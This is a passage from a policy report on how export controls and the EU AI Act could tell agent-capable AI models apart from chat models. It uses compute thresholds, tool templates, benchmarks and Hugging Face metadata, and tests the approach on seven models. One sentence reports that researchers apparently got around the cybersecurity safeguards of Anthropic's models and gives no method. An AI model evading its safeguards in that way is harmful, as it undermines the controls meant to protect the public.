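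Wassenaar's current entry still applies to the common kind of encryption, in which both parties use the same key, when the key is longer than 56 bits. Nearly all modern products use keys of 128 bits or more, so whether a product is controlled depends mostly on the exceptions. One covers mass-market products that anyone can buy at retail. Since 2000, US rules have also let people publish encryption source code with little more than a notice to the government, and later changes removed the notice requirement for most standard encryption.

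The mass-market exception applies only if users can't easily change the cryptographic functions. The drafters expected a seller's description of a product to stay accurate only if the buyer couldn't alter it. A comparable exemption for chat models would exclude most open-weight releases, because people can fine-tune them.

### Model weights and 10²⁶ operations

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the US export-control list as entry 4E091. The entry covered models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the count included later training such as fine-tuning. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, although some could use exceptions.

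The entry excluded open-weight models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This second exclusion would have relaxed the control automatically as open models improved, but applying it required a way to rank models by power.

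In explaining the rule, the bureau mentioned AI agents that interact with digital and physical systems, but agent training would have barely affected whether a model crossed the threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories totaling about 10 billion tokens would then take roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. In Raoof and colleagues' tests, that amount of training nearly doubled the model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

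The entry never had much practical effect. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against it. A new rule removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

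The new rule controls access to chips and has no replacement threshold for weights. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 300 B200s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This parameter limits how much computing these companies can rent, whatever kind of model they train or run with it.

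The Commerce Department has also controlled particular models by name. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. In a second letter on 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

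Controlling a model by name avoids having to choose a parameter, and this control responded to an ability that people had apparently demonstrated. But other developers cannot tell from it whether their models will be controlled next. Mayer Brown suggests that the government could later publish technical thresholds in a holding category of the export list. Even then, a letter of this kind works because the company still runs the model and can switch it off, which Moonshot AI could not do with copies of Kimi K3.

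### The EU's presumption and Annex XIII

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII, and can amend the threshold as technology changes.

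By the usual estimate, Kimi K2 is below the line. It has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The presumption therefore catches a general-purpose model from 2024 and misses one that Moonshot AI built for agent work a year later. (This is no fault in a threshold meant to find models with broad impact, but it makes compute a poor substitute for a test of agency.)

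Annex XIII comes closer to distinguishing agents from tools. It lists a model's size, training data and compute, input and output types, benchmark results, and reach among businesses and other users. Under the item on benchmarks, the Commission is to consider how well a model adapts to new tasks and "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to".

EU law already treats autonomy and tool access as relevant to a model's classification. The annex sets no unit, test or threshold for either, and leaves the Commission to weigh them with the other criteria. For downloadable weights, tool access also depends on each user's harness.

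Derivative models fall largely outside these compute rules. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Converting a chat model into an agent can take less than 0.01% of that original compute.

### "Specially designed" as a test of purpose

Some entries cover items *specially designed* for a use, without setting a numerical threshold. Hong Kong's list controls software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software". It excludes certain software updates, and its controls on the related technical knowledge make exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. A legislator could draft a similar entry for models specially designed to act as agents.

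US export rules have defined "specially designed" in detail since 2013. An item qualifies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or functions described in the control-list entry. Parts and software for use with a controlled item can also qualify, but the definition excludes some of them, such as parts developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products. To rely on that exclusion, a company needs documents from the time of development that show it intended both uses.

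This approach suits Devstral and KAT-Coder-V2, because their developers built them for agent work and described how. FunctionGemma is harder to classify. Google specially designed it to call functions, but it is close to an ordinary tool. General-purpose models are harder still. Alibaba could truthfully say that it developed its Qwen models for conversation, mathematics, coding and agent work, and a release for dual-purpose development might then exempt them. Without that release, the definition would cover nearly every recent general model whose training included agent runs.

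A purpose test also depends on design records. An exporter of aircraft parts can keep these records, but the makers of many derivative models probably don't have them.

### Applying the precedents to agent markers

The older parameters worked, to the extent that they did, because they met three conditions. The seller could determine the parameter's value from a product's specifications before shipping. That value changed little after the sale. The parameter also tracked the danger well enough that products above the threshold were mostly the ones that worried the government.

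Computers met the second condition only roughly, because buyers could connect ordinary machines into a cluster. The bureau cited the growth of such clusters in its 2006 rule as a reason for reviewing the controls. An agent harness creates a similar difficulty, since the user adds a part that the seller never shipped. A harness is easier to add, however, because it can take only thirty lines of code, while a supercomputer cluster needs a room full of hardware.

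The proposed markers do as follows on the same conditions:

| Marker | Can the developer measure it? | Does it stay fixed after release? | Does it track ability as an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call template | Yes, by reading a file | No, anyone can edit it | Weakly |
| Rule for retaining reasoning | Yes, by reading a file | No, anyone can edit it | Weakly, and it misses many agents |
| Agent training | Yes, from its own records, if the law defines it | The past does, but users can add training | Fairly well, but it covers most recent general models |
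| Context window | Yes | No, some extensions need only a new setting | Weakly |
| Endurance | Only through long, costly tests | No, it varies with the harness and fine-tuning | Well |
| Coding-agent label | Yes, the developer chooses it | No, others can rename copies | Well for models with the label, but it misses general agents |
| Benchmark score | Yes, in a named harness at a named effort setting | No, for the same reasons as endurance | Well, until models saturate the test |

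No marker meets all three conditions. Past agent training most resembles a property fixed at manufacture, but a regulator cannot confirm it by inspecting the model in the way an engineer could check a processor.

Training compute, the parameter lawmakers have chosen for AI, does well on the first two conditions. Developers know the figure because they have to plan and pay for the compute, and later fine-tuning barely changes it. It does badly on the third condition, as Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 show. A rule that combined compute with an agent benchmark would track the danger better, but the benchmark score would again depend on the harness.

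### Thresholds as triggers for review

A threshold that misclassifies some models can still be useful if crossing it only starts an examination. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute should serve as an initial filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny, and should not by itself determine what a developer must do to reduce risk. The EU's presumption works partly this way because a provider can contest it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ operations to help determine which developers must publish safety frameworks.

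A marker that classifies models poorly can still be useful for choosing which ones to test. Suppose that 1,000 new models include 100 capable agents, and that a marker flags 95 of the agents and 300 of the other models. A ban based on the marker would wrongly restrict 300 models. Testing only the flagged models would reduce the number to examine from 1,000 to 395 and miss five agents. A regulator could therefore choose a low threshold and tolerate many false positives, provided that reviews are quick and developers cannot easily avoid the flag.

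Timing is a harder problem for open-weight models. Export licensing works because the seller keeps the goods until the government decides, but a review that begins after someone uploads the weights is too late to keep them from anyone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a large developer, one such point is between the end of training and release, when it could run an agent benchmark and submit the result. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home has no equivalent unless the hosting sites check uploads.

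## Sorting the models released from 2023 to 2026

Reviewers have to turn the markers into a decision, whether they work before release or on a hosting site. Seven models released between July 2023 and September 2026 illustrate how much that decision depends on how the reviewer combines the markers. The seven are not a representative sample, since three come from Moonshot AI, and they are too few to give an error rate for any marker.

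### Seven models and their markers

The scores are percentages on SWE-bench Verified, except for Kimi K3, whose model card lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 instead. The comparison works without scores for the two oldest models.

| Model | Released | Tool template | Interleaved reasoning | Agent training declared | Context window (tokens) | Agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | July 2023 | No | No | No | 4,096 | – |
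| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | May 2024 | Yes | No | No | 32,768 | – |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | July 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | 128,000 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 256,000 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 2026 | Python code only | Yes | Not on the card | 1 million | 80.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Python code only | Yes | In the technical report | 1 million | 88.3 |
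| K2-Horizon 3.7B | September 2026 | Yes | Not stated | In the technical report | 512k | 65.6 |

Llama 2 is easy to classify as a chat model. Meta released it on 18 July 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 2-70B*. The model card text in Mintlify's *Model Details* describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, both used to make the model helpful and safe.

Classifying Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 takes some judgment. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* lists three changes from the previous version, which are a larger vocabulary, a new tokenizer and support for function calling. A model can support single function calls without training on multi-step tasks, so the table has "no" under agent training. The reported context window also varies by source. DeepInfra's *mistralai/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* gives 32,768 tokens, while Featherless's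 *Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3*, which dates the model to 22 May 2024, gives 4k. Both companies host the model, and the smaller figure is probably a limit of Featherless's service.

A script that looked only for a separate template file would have missed Kimi K2 Instruct before 11 August 2025 and found it afterwards. Moonshot AI moved the template into its own file that day, according to the changelog on FriendliAI's copy of the model card, which mentions no change to the weights. Moonshot had already modified the template twice, on 15 July to fix a bug that had broken multi-turn tool calls and again on 18 July.

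The column for declared training is the hardest to fill in. K2's card describes the model as "meticulously optimized for agentic capabilities", which implies training. Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot AI calls K3 an agentic model on its card, but the only relevant training detail there is that K3 was trained with its earlier reasoning preserved. An inspector has to read the technical report to learn about the reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

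In the model card for V4-Pro, DeepSeek mentions "domain-specific experts" without naming the domains. DeepSeek also lists nine agent benchmarks there, so an inspector could reasonably guess that agent work was one of the domains, but the card contains no explicit statement of this.

LLM Reference's *K2 Horizon 3.7B* dates K2-Horizon 3.7B to 3 September 2026. *K2-Horizon* documents its agent training at length. It describes interleaved reasoning for the search specialist behind the largest model, but does not establish whether the 3.7B model reasons the same way.

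### Three rules for combining the markers

In the following rules, a context window counts as a marker if it is longer than 200,000 tokens, and a score counts if it is at least 50%. The any-marker rule classifies a model as an agent if it has at least one of the five markers. The all-markers rule requires all five and counts missing evidence as a failure. The training-and-score rule requires only declared agent training and a score of at least 50%.

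| Model | Any marker | All markers | Training and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Agent | Tool | Tool |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | Agent | Tool | Agent |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Agent | Tool | Tool, going by the card |
| Kimi K3 | Agent | Tool | Tool by the card, agent by the technical report |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Agent | Tool | Agent |

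Only Llama 2 and Kimi K2 Thinking stay in the same class under all three rules. (Llama 2 has no score in the table, but chat models of its generation were so weak as agents that it would almost certainly miss 50%.)

The any-marker rule finds every strong agent, but it also includes Mistral 7B because of its tool slot. It would also include Llama 3.1 8B and even Qwen3-8B-Base, which has a copied template. The all-markers rule misses four of the five strong agents. V4-Pro and K3 fail it because their developers wrote the formatting rules in Python, and K2 Instruct fails it because it has a shorter context window and no long reasoning.

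These faults follow from how errors combine. Suppose that each of five markers wrongly flags 20% of the models that are not agents, and that the errors are independent. The share that at least one marker flags is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67,

so the any-marker rule would restrict two-thirds of the harmless models. If each marker also detects 90% of the agents, the all-markers rule finds only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of them. Real markers overlap, since a developer who trains an agent usually also adds a tool template and lengthens the window. That makes both figures less extreme, but it also means that five markers carry much less information than five independent pieces of evidence would.

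The training-and-score rule gives the most sensible results for these models, as long as the inspector reads technical reports as well as cards. An inspector who read only the cards would exempt V4-Pro and K3, the two strongest agents in the table. The rule also has the weaknesses of whichever test it names. For example, K3's card has no SWE-bench Verified score, so a rule that named that test could not classify K3 until someone ran the test on it.

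Switching to Terminal-Bench would reclassify other models. K2-Horizon 3.7B scores 39.7 on version 2.1 and would be classed as a tool. So would Kimi K2 Thinking, which scores 47.1 on the original version, according to FriendliAI's copy of its card. Llama 2 would then be the only model whose class never changes. V4-Pro scores 67.9 on version 2.0 and would still meet the score requirement. The three versions differ, so a regulator would have to retest the older models to compare them fairly.

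### How the classes changed from 2023 to 2026

Sorting general-purpose models would have been fairly easy in 2023. Llama 2 Chat had a short context window, no tool format and no agent training, and attempts to fine-tune such models for agent work were only beginning.

In 2024, the markers began to distinguish agent-trained models from chat models. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 could all write tool calls, but their developers offered them mainly as general assistants, so they could reasonably be called chat models with an extra feature. But by the end of that year, the SWE-Gym team had fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 coding model to repair software as an agent, though it did not yet do this very well.

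Models released in 2025 were the most mixed, and relying on any single marker would have misclassified some of them. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length but was not built for tool use. Kimi K2 Instruct was built for tool use, without long reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss models could do both, and Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, combined long reasoning with hundreds of tool calls.

Judging from prominent releases, not a full count, nearly all new general-purpose models from the leading families in 2026 had agent training. DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, Mistral Small 4 and the larger K2-Horizon models are meant for agent work, and even Trinity-Large-Preview was trained on recorded coding runs.

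The clearest exceptions are probably very small models. The smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, is designed for phones. Its reinforcement learning covered mathematics, coding, science and instruction following, with no specialist for tool use, and it scores 28.0 on BFCL v4, compared with 64.6 for the 3.7B model. Its mid-training data may still have included agent trajectories, so a training-based rule could count it as an agent even though it is closer in ability to what most people would call a tool.

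The models people download have changed more slowly than the models being released. baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, notes that none of the 25 most-downloaded models dates from 2026. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and many models of that size only classify text or compare documents, so the distinction between agent-trained and chat models hardly applies to them. A rule based on 2026 releases could work for new models but sort the models people download badly.

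### Three million repositories

An inspector can read seven model cards in an afternoon, but Hugging Face has far too many models to check this way. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes a snapshot of 2,942,466 public models on the site, including models for images, speech and other purposes. Users created about 100,000 of them in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate dataset of language models alone, with 317,133 entries.

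Most of the growth a regulator would have to follow comes from derivatives. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 40,000 in total. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Its count may be higher because it includes copies on other sites or models whose developers did not declare the parent model. A regulator who wanted to restrict "Qwen and its derivatives" would not know within a factor of two how many models that covered.

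Hugging Face's standard metadata does little to separate agent-trained models from chat models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) lists the main fields, including the model's name, task, software library, creation date, downloads and tags. No field is specifically for agent training. The task field separates text generation from image classification, but a chat model and a coding agent can both be listed as text generation.

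An *AI bill of materials* is a more detailed, machine-readable record of what went into a model, similar to the lists of components that software companies keep. Erfan and colleagues used an open-source program to generate these records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The format has a field for the type of autonomy, which was empty in every record. The empty fields don't prove that the developers had nothing to disclose, because the program may not be set up to find the information. Only 38,542 of the records (39%) named a dataset, and only 211 had a description with real content.

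Lineage could fill some of the gaps, because an inspector who knows a model's parent can start from the parent's class. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models and found that 29.6% had a tag naming a base model and 7.1% had one naming a dataset. Some models without a base-model tag are originals with no parent to name, but the missing tag doesn't distinguish them from undeclared derivatives.

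The inspector also needs to know how the uploader made the derivative. A *quantized* copy stores the same weights with less precision, so it has the same agent training as its parent. Fine-tuning can add agent skills or damage them, and a merge may combine an agent with a chat model. Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half of the language models they studied had no entry for the derivation method.

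A classifier trained on the models' tags and the names of their configuration settings predicted the missing entries. The setting names often offer clues because uploaders of derivative models tend to remove general settings, such as the one for output randomness, and add others for quantization or a special task. With the predictions filled in, the number of chains with a method listed for every step rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning was the most common pattern.

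The recovered links are predictions, so some will be wrong. They also show only the kind of change, such as fine-tuning, and not what the model was trained to do. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on software-repair runs doesn't require adding or removing any settings, so the classifier could at best identify the result as a fine-tune, not as a model trained to repair software.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) collected downloads, sizes and developers for all models on the site, but recorded training methods and traced parent models only for a sample of the most prominent ones.

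### Why a good marker can still be mostly wrong

At this scale, the share of models that are agentic matters as much as the quality of the marker. Suppose a regulator has 100,000 models, of which 5% are agentic, and a marker with a *sensitivity* of 90% (it flags 90% of the agentic models) and a *specificity* of 80% (it leaves 80% of the others unflagged).

Of the 5,000 agentic models, it flags 4,500. Of the 95,000 others, it wrongly flags 19,000. The regulator therefore has 23,500 flagged models, and only 19% of them are agentic. In general, if b is the share of agentic models, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of flagged models that are agentic is

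b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c)).

The same marker looks much better in a group that contains more agents:

| Agentic share of 100,000 models | Models flagged | Flagged models that are agentic | Agentic models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23,500 | 19% | 500 |
| 20% | 34,000 | 53% | 2,000 |
| 50% | 55,000 | 82% | 5,000 |

If a regulator tested a marker on prominent releases from 2026, a high share of those models would probably be agentic. The same marker could produce mostly false alarms when applied to all open-weight models, including older and smaller ones. If 5% of all the models were agentic, the marker's specificity would have to rise from 80% to about 95% for half of the flagged models to be agentic.

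Tool tokens are a poor way to identify agent-trained models. At least 255 of the 400 popular chat models that Zhan and colleagues surveyed have tokens for tools or reasoning. If a marker flagged that share, about 64%, of a group in which 5% of the models were agentic, at most 8% of the flagged models would be agentic, even if the marker caught every agentic model.

If the regulator gave all 23,500 flagged models a short agent test as a second check, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 5,225 would remain flagged, and 82% of those would be agentic. This assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to the marker's. The regulator would also have to run all 23,500 models.

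Derivatives make the errors harder to predict from these percentages. If a developer leaves a tool slot in the template of a weak model and 10,000 people publish variants of it, a script that reads templates will wrongly flag all 10,000. A regulator who measured the marker's specificity on parent models could therefore get a very different result on their derivatives. Correcting the parent's record could also fix thousands of errors at once if the derivatives name their parent.

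### Alternatives to two classes

A regulator could avoid scanning every file by publishing a named list of restricted models. This is practical despite the size of Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (2026) identifies about 1,500 main open models on which the rest of the ecosystem builds, and a well-staffed agency could examine that many individually. Downloads are also concentrated, with 1.5% of the repositories receiving 99.2% of them, according to baeke.info's summary. Private directories already label models as agentic. LLM Reference, for example, lists "agentic" as the specialisation of K2-Horizon 3.7B.

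The entries would have to name particular weights, because one family can include both a phone model and a strong agent, as K2-Horizon does. A developer can also release very different weights under the same name, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. The list would also need a rule for derivatives. The simplest is that a derivative inherits its parent's class until someone tests it. That works well for quantized copies of agents, but it would miss chat models that people had converted into agents. Anyone could also evade the rule by uploading a copy under a new name with no parent tag.

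A graded score would avoid the need for a single cutoff on a continuous range. Epoch AI already has a similar index for general capability, which gives Llama 2 70B a score of 106, level with an early GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the best model has 173. Llama 2 ranked 4th of 19 tracked models at release and now ranks 214th of 248. Its rank fell as better models came out, without anyone having to change its legal class. An agency score could work the same way, with light legal duties for models with low scores and stricter ones for models with high scores.

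But a single number would hide large differences between kinds of agent work. Kimi K3 is far ahead of the largest K2-Horizon model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 88.3 against 70.2, but slightly behind it on the τ³-Banking customer-service test, at 33.4 against 34.0. Their order on a combined scale would depend on how much weight the regulator gave each test. Grading also requires test results for every model, and Epoch AI's index covers only 248 of the three million models. A law would still have to set the score at which each duty begins, which would replace one large cutoff with several smaller ones.

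A third class, for undetermined models, would at least show where evidence is missing. A regulator could classify a model as an agent if a test showed that it could do agent work, and as a tool if it had no tool format, no sign of agent training and a low test score. All other models would be undetermined. Of the seven models, the five most recent would be agents. Mistral 7B would be undetermined, and so would Llama 2 until someone recorded a low score for it.

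It is hard to decide how the law should treat undetermined models. Treating them as tools would reward developers who disclose nothing, while treating them as agents would restrict hobbyists. Regulators face the same choice over undocumented training. Without a deadline for testing, most models on Hugging Face would remain undetermined indefinitely.

A usage threshold could keep the class manageable. Erfan and colleagues' cutoff of 100 downloads left only about 3% of the models on the site. If models of undetermined status carried no duties below a set number of downloads and had to be tested above it, the regulator could concentrate on widely used models. Combined with a named list of the main parent models, this is probably the most workable alternative. It would still miss a model that one operator downloads once and runs on a thousand machines, because download counts don't measure how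 much a model is used after it is downloaded.
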